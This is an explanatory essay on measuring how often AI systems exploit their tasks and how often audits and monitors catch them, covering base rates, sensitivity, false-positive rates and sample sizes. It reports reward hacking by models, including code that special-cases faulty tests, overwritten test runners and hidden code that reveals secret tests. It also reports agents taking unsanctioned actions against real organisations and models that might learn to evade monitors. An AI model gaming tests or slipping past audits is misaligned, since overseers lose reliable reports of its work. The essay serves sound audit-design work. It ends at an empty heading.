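# Base rates and detection sensitivity: how often AI systems exploit their tasks, and how often audits catch them

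## Two numbers: how often exploitation happens and how often it is caught

In an audit of an AI system, people or programs check what the system did for misbehaviour. Readers often confuse two numbers that matter in an audit. The base rate (also called prevalence) is the share of cases in which the system misbehaves, whether or not anybody notices. The sensitivity is the share of those cases that the auditor catches, so a low sensitivity is a problem with the audit rather than the model. The published figure is usually the share of all cases that the auditor flagged, which depends on both the base rate and the sensitivity.

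Suppose an auditor reads the records of 1,000 runs and flags 50 of them, or 5%. Someone checks all 50 flags and finds every one correct. If only those 50 runs contained misbehaviour, the auditor caught everything. If 130 runs did (13%), the auditor caught 38% of them and missed 80. The published figure is 5% in both cases, and checking the flags again won't show which case is true, because any missed misbehaviour is in the 950 runs that nobody flagged.

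Real audits end up in this position. In *RSI-Master* (2026), a paper about agents that run experiments to improve AI models, an AI auditor checks the experiments and human experts recheck every hack it identifies. The recheck removes false alarms but doesn't show how many hacks the AI auditor missed.

### What counts as an exploit

A model exploits a task when it reaches its goal or score in a way that goes against the task's rules or purpose. Exploiting the score that developers use to train or test a model is usually called reward hacking.

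A coding task might ask for a function that adds up a list of numbers, but include a test that wrongly expects [2, 3] to give 6. No correct function can pass that test. A model could report the error, or it could add a line that returns 6 whenever the input is exactly [2, 3]. The function would then pass every test, and a grader who looked only at test results would give it full marks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran this kind of experiment on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems with tests altered so that no solution true to the specification passes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks (21.7%), every time by fitting its code to the faulty test.

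Other exploits target the grading itself. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models in training could overwrite the function that ran the tests, and some replaced it with a version that did nothing. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hide code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

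Counting exploits requires a unit, which can be one turn (a single step in which the model writes or acts), one run of a task, or one whole model. A transcript is the record of what a model wrote and did in one run. An auditor is a person, program or model that inspects transcripts and flags exploitation, and a monitor is an auditor that runs continuously.

One also needs the ground truth, meaning which units actually contain an exploit. Ghosh uses impossible tasks, where any pass must be a cheat. Other researchers insert or induce exploits themselves, so they know the answer in advance. Often, people have to read the units to label them. METR (2025) published a dataset of agent runs, 2,690 of which people had reviewed by hand. It presumed another 8,229 to be benign without a thorough check and estimated that 6% of those, or roughly 490, were mislabelled. METR reports its monitor results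 only for the runs that people reviewed, which seems the right choice.

Ground truth also depends on how a study defines exploitation, and studies differ on whether failed attempts count. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts every attempt as a positive, on the grounds that a monitor's job is to flag the attempt. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* puts failed attempts in a separate category. Including or excluding them changes the base rate, and it can also change the sensitivity if failed attempts are easier or harder to spot than successful ones.

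### One table of counts

Suppose an auditor reads all 10,000 of a model's runs, and 2% of the runs contain an exploit. The auditor catches 60% of the exploits and wrongly flags 1% of the clean runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an exploit | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Clean runs | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| All runs | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

The base rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The sensitivity, called recall or the true-positive rate in machine learning, is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean runs that the auditor flags, which is 98 out of 9,800, or 1%. Specificity, a term from medical testing, is one minus the false-positive rate, or 99%. The flag rate is the share of all runs that the auditor flags, which is 218 out of 10,000, or 2.18%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain an exploit, which is 120 out of 218,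 or 55%.

All of this assumes that the auditor looks at all of the system's activity. The share it looks at is called coverage. At 10% coverage, with runs picked at random, the same auditor would catch about 12 of the 200 exploits, though its sensitivity on the runs it reads would still be 60%.

Some papers keep these quantities apart in their notation. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) writes the hack rate as P(Y = 1), where Y = 1 means that a hack occurred, and uses a separate letter, Z, for the monitor's flag. In those terms sensitivity is P(Z = 1 | Y = 1), the chance of a flag given a hack, and precision is the reverse, P(Y = 1 | Z = 1), the chance of a hack given a flag. The flag rate is P(Z = 1), and it has two parts:

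flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

In the example that is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218.

The auditor missed 80 exploits and raised 98 false alarms, but these errors nearly cancel, so its flag rate of 2.18% is close to the true 2%. With a false-positive rate of 3%, it would flag 414 runs, about twice the number of exploits. At the original false-positive rate, if the developer improved the model and halved the base rate to 1%, the flag rate would fall by only about a quarter, to 1.59%. A model that never exploited anything would still draw 100 flags.

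The base rate depends heavily on the setting as well as the model. Ghosh gave Sonnet the same 60 impossible tasks twice, the second time with a sentence in the prompt saying that an AI reviewer would check the full transcript for cheating. The number of cheats fell from 22 to 8. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, found hacking far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. So a claim such as "this model exploits 2% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and instructions.

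Sensitivity depends on both the auditor and the exploits it is looking for. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a monitor, hid the models' reasoning from it, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 2% of honest passes. On one benchmark, the monitor caught 86% of the hacks by one model, gpt-oss-20b, and 61% of the hacks by a group of models with prior character training. The paper attributes the gap mostly to which tasks each model hacked on. A sensitivity figure should therefore state which exploits it was measured on.

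### Three meanings of "detection rate"

The phrase "detection rate" causes much of the confusion, because people use it for three different quantities.

How often exploitation is caught can mean the share of exploits caught, which is the sensitivity. The 61% and 86% in *It's Just a Small Weapon* are sensitivities, and the sensitivity in the table of counts is 60%.

It can also mean the share of all runs flagged, which is 2.18% in the table. METR's "detected cheating rate" is close to this, since it measures how much cheating METR found out of everything it looked at. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated on the same agent software.

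How often exploitation is caught can also mean the chance that an audit finds at least one exploit, called the audit detection probability. In the example, each run has a 1.2% chance of containing an exploit that the auditor catches (2% × 60%). An audit of 100 independent runs catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. The probability is about 11% with 10 runs and 97% with 300.

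So one model and one auditor can have a "detection rate" of 60%, 2.18% or 70%, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake.

Changing the unit of counting changes all of these figures again. Suppose each of the 10,000 runs has 50 turns, each exploit spans four turns, and the auditor marks one turn in every run it flags.

| | Counted by turn | Counted by run |
|---|---|---|
| Units in total | 500,000 | 10,000 |
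| Units with exploitation | 800 | 200 |
| Base rate | 0.16% | 2% |
| Exploiting units flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 15% | 60% |
| Flag rate | 0.04% | 2.18% |
| Chance that 100 random units include a caught exploit | 2.4% | 70% |

The model and the auditor are the same in every column, although a sensitivity of 15% sounds hopeless and one of 60% sounds passable.

If the unit is the whole model, the base rate is the share of models that ever exploit their tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used a monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, so the base rate is 100% by model, though lower by run. Sensitivity is now the share of exploiting models that the audit catches, which for an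 audit of 100 runs per model is the 70% chance of finding something. With a false-positive rate of 1% per run, a model that never cheats still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 runs, so auditors have to check the flags before judging the model.

Published counts don't all use the same unit. *CheatBench* (2026) counts episodes, meaning single interactions with a task, in most of its categories. In software engineering, it counts each task once and labels it positive if the model cheats in any recorded attempt. If a model cheats in 2% of attempts and makes ten independent attempts at each task, about 18% of tasks would be labeled positive. *RSI-Master* counts each of an agent's submitted experiments once, however many violations affected it, and records blocked attempts separately.

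Some tallies count instances rather than runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's tally of 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 runs. That works out to 16%, but this is the share of runs with unsanctioned action only if no run contained more than one instance.

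### Three misreadings

One mistake is to take the flag rate for the base rate. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied models that reach correct answers to hard science questions by guessing or searching instead of deriving them. They had experts label a sample of solutions and compared the labels with the flags of an automatic detector. The experts found hacking in 35.2% of the solutions and the detector flagged 32.4%, which looks like good agreement. But the detector missed 40 of the 103 hacks and flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions, so about a third of its flags were wrong. (The 35.2% isn't a natural base rate either. The researchers deliberately filled the sample with suspicious solutions so as to have enough hacks to study.)

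Ren and colleagues conclude that the hack rates they report for whole benchmarks are lower bounds, because misses outnumbered false alarms. That was true at this mix of hacked and clean solutions. If only 10% of solutions were hacked and the detector kept the same error rates, it would flag about 21%, more than double the true rate. The error rates evidently vary, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions on easy problems. Still, a reported rate is a lower bound only where misses outnumber false alarms, and this has to be checked in each setting where the claim is used.

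When one model gets fewer flags than another, it may exploit less, or it may exploit in ways that the auditor doesn't recognise. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

High sensitivity also doesn't imply low risk. In Ghosh's main study, an AI judge caught all 55 of the models' cheats. That is an excellent result, though it is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 95%, but Sonnet still cheated on 21.7% of impossible tasks. The number of missed exploits depends on both the auditor's sensitivity and how often the model exploits its tasks. Over 10,000 runs, an auditor with 95% sensitivity misses 100 exploits if the model exploits 20% of the runs, while an auditor with only 50% sensitivity misses 50 if the model exploits 1%.

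An audit that finds no exploitation does not show that the model never exploits its tasks. Assuming that it does is probably the most tempting mistake. With the auditor and model from the table, an audit of 100 runs finds nothing 30% of the time, although the model exploits 2% of runs. A model may also show no exploitation because it never had the opportunity. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how reward hacking emerges in training, measures confirmed cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. If it used all solutions instead, a model too weak to pass any tests would have a hacking rate of zero, which would not show whether it resists cheating.

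AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the capability results it publishes. The qualifier matters because AISI would not know about an exploit that every reviewer missed.

An audit that finds nothing is more informative when the auditors state a target rate, the lowest base rate they set out to detect or rule out. In a pilot of 36 runs with a small model, Ghosh found none in which the model claimed success while hiding a failure, and reports that the true rate is likely below about 8%. That figure assumes that the check caught every hidden failure. If it caught only 60% of them, the same result would rule out only rates above about 13%.

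## The bar that a base rate sets

An auditor who catches 60% of exploits may be good enough for one purpose but not for another. An audit might have to keep the number of missed exploits low, show that exploitation is rarer than some stated rate, or give reviewers flags that are worth their time. Each purpose sets a different bar for the auditor, and each bar depends on the base rate. In the formulas below, p is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate.

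### Keeping misses below a limit

Suppose a developer runs a model N times and an auditor checks every run. On average Np runs contain an exploit. The auditor misses a share 1 − s of those, so Np(1 − s) exploits get through. If the developer can tolerate T misses, then Np(1 − s) ≤ T, which rearranges to

s ≥ 1 − T/(Np)

If a developer can tolerate 100 missed exploits in a million runs, the sensitivity its auditor needs depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the model produces 10,000 exploits, and the auditor must catch at least 99% of them. At 0.1%, it produces 1,000, and the auditor must catch at least 90%. At 0.01%, it produces only 100, so the developer would stay within the limit without an auditor. An auditor with 60% sensitivity is good enough only if the base rate is 0.025% or lower.

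The developer can also reduce the number of missed exploits by changing the model instead of the auditor. With a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, an auditor misses 1,000 exploits in a million tasks. Raising the sensitivity to 99% would cut that to 100, and so would making the model exploit its tasks a tenth as often. Lowering the base rate sometimes takes little work. When Ghosh added a sentence about an AI reviewer to the prompt, Sonnet's cheats fell from 22 to 8. For an auditor with 90% sensitivity, a drop of that size would reduce missed exploits as much as raising the sensitivity to about 96%.

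The tolerance T depends on how much harm one miss does. If a missed exploit costs an engineer an hour of debugging, a hundred of them in a million runs is bearable. If a miss could mean that an agent attacks a real company's network, the developer might set T at 0.1, which is roughly a one-in-ten chance of a single miss. The bar is then 99.9% even at a base rate of 0.01%. (T is an average, so some batches of runs will be worse. To be 95% sure of at most 100 misses, the developer has to aim for about 85. That only moves the 99% bar to 99.15%, provided the misses are independent.)

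Exploits in unread runs get through too, so if the auditor reads only a share c of the runs, s in the formula becomes cs. At a base rate of 0.1%, a spot check of 10% of runs lets through about 900 of the 1,000 exploits expected in a million runs, even if the auditor catches every exploit in the runs it reads.

Accountants use the same reasoning when they audit a company's books. Their standard model is

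audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an account contains a serious error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the outside auditors miss it as well. The auditors decide how much audit risk, the product of these three, they can accept. They then estimate the inherent and control risks and work out how thorough their own tests must be. If they accept an audit risk of 5%, and the inherent risk is 80% and the control risk 50%, there is a 40% chance that the account contains a serious error the company's checks missed, and the auditors can miss at most 12.5% of such errors. If better controls bring the control risk down to 10%, they can miss up to 62.5%.

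This is equivalent to the formula for limiting misses. Inherent risk times control risk corresponds to p, detection risk to 1 − s, and audit risk to T/N, the share of runs in which an exploit goes undetected.

Auditing standards nevertheless require some direct testing of every material account, however low the estimated risk, because the estimate could be wrong. The same caution applies to the developer who switched the auditor off at 0.01%. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1,000 exploits get through instead of 100, and with no auditor running the developer may not find out. Multiplying the risks also assumes the checks fail for unrelated reasons. A dishonest finance director may both get around the company's controls and mislead the outside auditors, and two monitors built on the same language model may well miss the same exploits.

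### Ruling out a rate

Auditors often want to support a claim such as "this model exploits fewer than 1% of its runs" by reading a sample of runs. We assume for now that runs are independent and that people check every flag, so no false alarms survive. As in the earlier calculation for 100 runs, an audit of n runs then finds at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

To rule out a target rate p with 95% confidence, the auditors need (1 − ps)ⁿ, the chance of finding nothing, to be at most 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ps). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − ps) is about −ps when ps is small, this is roughly

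n ≥ 3/(ps)

At a sensitivity of 50%, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 598 runs with no exploit found. Ruling out 0.01% takes about 60,000.

With a perfect auditor, the formula becomes the "rule of three" from medicine. If none of the n patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and its origin is unknown. Ghosh's limit of about 8% after 36 clean runs fits the rule, since 3/36 is 8.3%.

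The rule's reliability depends on how well the trial looked for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. If an audit of n cases finds no exploits, the 95% upper limit on the exploit rate should be 3/(ns), where s is the fraction of exploits the audit catches. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

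The same formula gives the minimum sensitivity an audit needs. Auditors who have time to read 1,000 runs need a sensitivity of about 30% to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 60% to rule out 0.5%. To rule out a rate below about 0.3%, even a perfect auditor would need more runs.

The 95% means that if the model exploited 1% of its runs, an audit of this size would find at least one exploit 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a model with a clean audit has only a 5% chance of exploiting 1% of its runs. That chance also depends on a base rate counted by model instead of by run, which is the share of comparable models that exploit 1% of their runs. If that share is 80% and the other 20% of models never exploit their runs, a model with a clean audit of 598 runs still has a 17% chance of being one of the exploiters.

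Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan how many transcripts to read when looking for benchmark flaws, such as answers left where a model can find them or questions whose answers a model can guess. To say that fewer than 5% of transcripts show a given flaw, they need 59 clean transcripts with a perfect grader, or 119 with a grader who catches the flaw half the time. Both figures agree with the formula.

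For a limit of 2.5%, the paper gives 99 and 199 transcripts, but the formula gives 119 and 239. The paper's figures are exactly right for a limit of 3%, so this looks like a mistake in the label or the rounding. The error isn't large, but someone who read 199 transcripts and claimed to have ruled out a rate of 2.5% would have about 92% confidence instead of 95%.

The choice of 50% sensitivity matters more. The paper calls it conservative for an AI scanner, but some of its scanners fell well below that when the researchers compared them with human graders. At 25% sensitivity, ruling out a 5% rate takes 239 clean transcripts, twice as many as planned.

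Mohl and colleagues also assume no false positives, because people will verify every flag before anyone calls a benchmark flawed. The method would not work without that verification, since an auditor with a 1% false-positive rate would have only a 0.2% chance of raising no flags in 598 clean runs. The reviewers also need to be accurate, because wrongly dismissing true flags lowers the sensitivity of the whole audit.

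All of these calculations need a value for s, which is hard to measure. Mohl and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 confirmed violations to measure a sensitivity near 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of transcripts contain a violation, someone has to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 violations. The researchers confirmed fewer than 100, even though they favored transcripts that seemed likely to contain violations.

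Showing that an auditor reaches 99% sensitivity is harder still. For 95% confidence, the auditor would have to catch 299 exploits out of 299, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. At a base rate of 1%, collecting that many exploits from ordinary runs means labelling about 30,000 runs by some more reliable method, which is a good reason to plant exploits instead.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the formula to people in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that staff at AI companies no longer understand the code and experiments that AI systems produce for them. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the team responsible for it, somewhat like examiners at a thesis defence. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the work fails and any release that depends on it has to wait.

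According to the paper, a company needs 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of its work would fail, 44 if 10% would, and 90 if 5% would. The 25% target is high because the audits are mainly meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. For lower rates, the paper recommends choosing some audits based on warning signs instead of at random.

That calculation leaves out sensitivity. If "failure" means that a team doesn't understand its work, the figures assume that auditors always notice. But teams may prepare, and the paper recommends that auditors probe for rehearsed answers. If auditors catch only half of the teams that don't understand their work, a company needs 35 audits instead of 17 to have a 99% chance of finding a problem. With 17, its chance is 90%. If "failure" instead means that the auditors fail the team, 17 is correct. But if auditors catch only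 half of the cases, a 25% failure rate means that teams don't understand 50% of the work.

Vets face the same problem when they want to show that a region is free of an animal disease. They can't prove that no animal is infected, so they choose a "design prevalence" and test enough animals that they would very probably find a case if the disease were at least that common. With a design prevalence of 2% and a test that catches 90% of infected animals, they need 165 negative tests for 95% confidence. Vets can sometimes justify their design prevalence because a contagious disease, once established, rarely stays below a certain level. Exploitation in one run doesn't usually spread to the next, so it has no such floor, and the developer has to base the target rate on how much exploitation it can tolerate.

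### Exploits that cluster in a few tasks

The calculation above treats each run as an independent draw, but exploits probably cluster in certain tasks. If a task has a leaked answer or a faulty test, every model that attempts it has a chance to exploit it. In the transcripts that Mohl and colleagues used to develop their scanners, human graders found at least a potential leak of the answer in every task of the easy version of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models reproduce published research, but very few in the other benchmarks.

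Clustering doesn't matter if the auditors pick runs at random from everything the model did, since each pick still has a chance p of containing an exploit. But if they take many runs from a few tasks, which is tempting when each task takes a lot of work to set up, they are much more likely to miss exploits.

Suppose that a model exploits 1% of tasks every time it attempts them and never exploits the rest, so the base rate is 1% of runs. An auditor with 50% sensitivity who reads 600 runs, each from a different task, has a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit. If the 600 runs come from 60 tasks with ten runs each, the chance falls to 45%, because more than half the time none of the 60 tasks is one that the model exploits. With ten runs per task, the auditor would need 299 tasks, or 2,990 runs, to get back to 95%.

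Mohl and colleagues say that their independence assumption may make confidence intervals too cautious when tasks are highly correlated, for instance because they all come from one template. That can be true if a flaw affects either every task or none, since a few transcripts would show which. If exploits cluster in a few tasks and the auditors read several runs of each, the assumption instead makes the audit seem more conclusive than it is.

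Vets deal with this by setting two design prevalences, one for the share of herds infected and another for the share of animals infected within an infected herd. Suppose these are 1% and 20%, and the test again catches 90% of infected animals. Testing ten animals per herd then detects an infected herd about 86% of the time, so the vets need to test 346 herds for a 95% chance of finding the infection. An audit of AI runs could treat tasks as herds and runs as animals, and report how many tasks it covered as well as how many runs. Bodkin and colleagues similarly recommend spreading random audits across a company's units.

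A more serious problem is that an auditor's misses can also cluster. A sensitivity of 50% might mean that the auditor has an even chance of catching any given exploit, or that it always catches half of the kinds of exploit and never catches the others. If a model uses only one kind, and that kind is equally likely to be one the auditor always catches or one it never catches, reading 598 runs at a base rate of 1% gives a 50% chance of finding an exploit. Reading 60,000 runs wouldn't improve that chance, so it would be better to add a second auditor that works differently.

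### Making flags worth reading

Somebody has to check the flags, and that person will want a reasonable share of them to be right. In N runs the auditor raises Nps true flags and N(1 − p)f false ones, so the precision is ps/(ps + (1 − p)f). If the reviewer wants a precision of at least q, rearranging gives

f ≤ sp(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))

For a precision of one half, this simplifies to f ≤ sp/(1 − p), which is almost the same as sp when exploits are rare. With a sensitivity of 50% and a base rate of 1%, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.5%. If the base rate is 0.01%, the limit falls to about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 clean runs. Raising the sensitivity from 50% to 100% only doubles the permitted false-positive rate, while base rates can differ by a factor of a thousand.

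The classic version of this argument comes from a computer security paper, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It assumes a small office network that writes a million log records a day and faces two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. An intruder therefore accounts for 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If an alarm system caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of break-ins at the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be real. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the system never missed a break-in.

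Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful an intrusion detection system can be, partly because he expected a security officer who kept finding nothing to start ignoring the alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. No one had tested this for computer intrusions at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He read these studies as showing that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

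He advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to catch, not with the number of harmless events. This also avoids a bar that changes with the unit of counting. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs with 50 turns each, the auditor raised 120 true flags whether one counts by run or by turn. For at least half of the flags to be right, at most 120 can be false. That limit is a false-positive rate of 1.2% by run and 0.024% by turn, so the bar sounds fifty times stricter by turn, although the reviewer would see the same list of flags.

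The problem remained two decades later. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that raises false alarms on 0.37% of packets, a rate typical of published systems. The detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is close to a worst case, because it treats every packet as a separate event, and analysts could presumably group many of the alarms. But grouping would have to remove nearly all of them before an ordinary security team could cope.

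How far this carries over to AI audits depends on the base rate. At a rate of 20%, close to Sonnet's on Ghosh's impossible tasks, an auditor with 50% sensitivity could wrongly flag 12.5% of clean runs and half of its flags would still be correct. False alarms become the main difficulty when exploits are rare, as they hopefully are in ordinary use.

The right precision also depends on how much work a flag takes to check and how much a catch is worth. If checking a flag takes ten minutes and each exploit caught saves two days' work, a precision of 2% is good enough as long as the reviewer stays attentive, since each catch takes a little over eight hours of checking on average. Where one miss could be disastrous, a developer should accept many false alarms.

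Developers can also put a second auditor between the first one and the reviewer. If the first wrongly flags 1% of clean runs and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those flags, the combined false-positive rate is 0.01%. But the second auditor will also reject some correct flags. If the two have sensitivities of 50% and 90%, the combined sensitivity is 45%, assuming again that their errors are unrelated. Mohl and colleagues' scanners for leaked answers show how large this trade-off can be. Flagging a transcript when either of two scanners did gave a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20%, while a stricter way of combining them gave 39% and 4%. A developer who makes an auditor stricter to reduce the reviewers' work therefore moves it further from the bar for limiting misses.

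### How the bars move with the base rate

The table puts the three bars side by side. The last two columns assume a sensitivity of 50%.

| Base rate | Sensitivity needed to miss at most 100 exploits in a million runs | Clean runs needed to rule out this rate | Highest false-positive rate at which half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 59 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 598 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5,990 | 0.05% |
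| 0.01% | 0% | about 60,000 | 0.005% |

As exploitation becomes more common, limiting the number of misses gets harder, while ruling out a given rate and producing useful flags both get easier. Whether an auditor is good enough therefore depends on the base rate and the auditor's purpose. An auditor with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% is fine for testing whether a model exploits its task in 10% of runs, but it would be a terrible last line of defence for that model because it would miss 50,000 exploits in every million runs.

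Improving a model can make its auditor look worse. Suppose the same auditor watches a model that exploits 1% of its runs, and half of the flags are right. Retraining then cuts the model's base rate to 0.1%. Missed exploits fall from 5,000 to 500 per million runs, but now only 9% of the flags are right. The reviewers will probably complain that the auditor has got worse, although it hasn't changed.

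The base rate in the middle column, unlike the others, is a target that the auditors choose, and the model's actual rate may be higher or lower. A developer can derive the target from the number of missed exploits it will accept. If 100 exploits in a million runs are acceptable, then a model that exploits its task in at most 0.01% of runs needs no monitor, and ruling out anything higher takes about 60,000 clean runs at 50% sensitivity. If the developer can read only 6,000 runs, a clean result rules out rates above 0.1%, and the developer needs a monitor with 90% sensitivity to keep misses to about 100. With 30,000 clean runs, a monitor with 50% sensitivity would be enough. A developer can therefore read fewer runs before release if it uses a more sensitive monitor afterwards, but only if the model meets the same sort of tasks after release as it did in the audit.

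Auditors can also raise the base rate by running agents that deliberately try to cheat on a benchmark, as Mohl and colleagues suggest, so that its weaknesses appear in more transcripts. If an ordinary model exploits a weakness in 1% of runs and an agent told to look for it does so in 50%, an auditor with 50% sensitivity needs 11 runs instead of 598 for a 95% chance of catching the exploit at least once. Auditors can therefore find out whether a benchmark can be exploited with far fewer runs, but they would still need 598 runs of the ordinary model to learn whether it exploits the weakness less than 1% of the time.

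## Working back from flags to the true rate

Someone who knows an auditor's error rates can work back from its flag rate to the base rate. With r for the flag rate, the formula from the table of counts is

r = ps + (1 − p)f

Collecting the terms in p gives r = f + p(s − f), and therefore

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

For the example of 10,000 runs, the formula gives (0.0218 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01) = 2%, the true base rate. Subtracting f removes the flags a model would get even if it never exploited a task, and dividing by s − f corrects for missed exploits.

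Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. People who use software to count how many texts fall into each category call it the adjusted count.

The formula can give a negative answer, which usually means that error rates measured on one set of runs don't hold for another. Ren and colleagues' detector had a sensitivity of 61% and a false-positive rate of 17% on the solutions that experts labelled. It flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, and with those rates the formula gives a hack rate of −33%. Someone would have to label a sample of the easy solutions before correcting the 2.2% figure.

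### How errors in s and f carry over

If the auditors know only that the false-positive rate lies between 0.5% and 1.5%, the same flag rate of 2.18% implies a base rate anywhere from 2.8% down to 1.2%. If the false-positive rate were 2.18%, false alarms could account for every flag. Uncertainty about the sensitivity matters less here, since a range of 50% to 70% moves the estimate only from 2.4% to 1.7%.

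When exploitation is common, errors in s matter more than errors in f. At a base rate of 20%, the auditor would flag 12.8% of runs. The same range for f would put the estimate between 19.3% and 20.7%, while the same range for s would put it between 17.1% and 24.1%. An error in f shifts the estimate by a roughly fixed number of percentage points, so it matters far more at a base rate of 0.2% than at 20%. An error in s changes the estimate by a roughly fixed proportion.

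To measure s and f, people have to label a separate sample of runs, often called a calibration set, and compare their labels with the auditor's flags. Suppose they label m₁ exploits and m₀ clean runs, and the auditor reads n other runs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in this notation is

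[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The terms in the square brackets come from errors in the flag rate, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, in that order. When p is small, p² almost wipes out the sensitivity term, while the false-positive term keeps nearly its full weight. For the running example, with 10,000 audited runs and 100 labelled exploits, the formula gives these margins:

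| Labelled clean runs | 95% margin around the 2% estimate | Share of the variance due to f |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.3 points | 97% |
| 1,000 | ±1.2 points | 75% |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points | 24% |

In 100 clean runs, the auditor would raise one false alarm on average, which is too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. For a fixed number of labels, the variance in this example is smallest with about ten clean runs for every exploit.

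The divisor (s − f)² matters most for weak auditors. The flag rate would change by s − f if the base rate went from 0 to 100%. If an auditor catches 5% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, the flag rate can only change by four percentage points, so an error of 0.1 points in the flag rate becomes an error of 2.5 points in the estimated base rate. If s equals f, the auditor flags exploits and clean runs at the same rate, and its flags contain no information about the base rate.

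A recent audit of political attitudes shows how wide the resulting intervals can be. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested how often 17 language models endorse authoritarian views. In one part, the models responded freely to statements from psychological questionnaires, and a response counted as authoritarian only if all three AI judges agreed. On 200 human-labelled responses, this procedure had a sensitivity of 38% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Since s − f is only 0.35 (0.38 − 0.03), each percentage point of flags above 3% adds nearly three points to the corrected rate.

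For one model, EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate is 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 100%. The corrected rate implies that the judges flagged about 21% of its responses. If their true sensitivity were also 21%, those flags would mean that every response was authoritarian. Einwiller and colleagues got the interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the calculation. They redrew the labelled sample as well as the models' responses, so the interval includes the uncertainty about the judges. A narrow interval around 21% would have been wrong because the judges miss some authoritarian responses.

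They did much better with realistic writing tasks, where they fine-tuned a single judge to have a very low false-positive rate. The highest corrected rate there was 7.7%, with an interval from 4.8% to 14.1%.

Bootstrapping accounts for the size of the labelled sample but not for whether it resembles the cases under audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 labelled pairs, so the true false-positive rate could be between under 1% and about 9%, and the paper redraws that count in its bootstrap. But the labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper assumes that the same error rates apply to those pairs, which it calls "plausible but untested".

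### Using the labels directly

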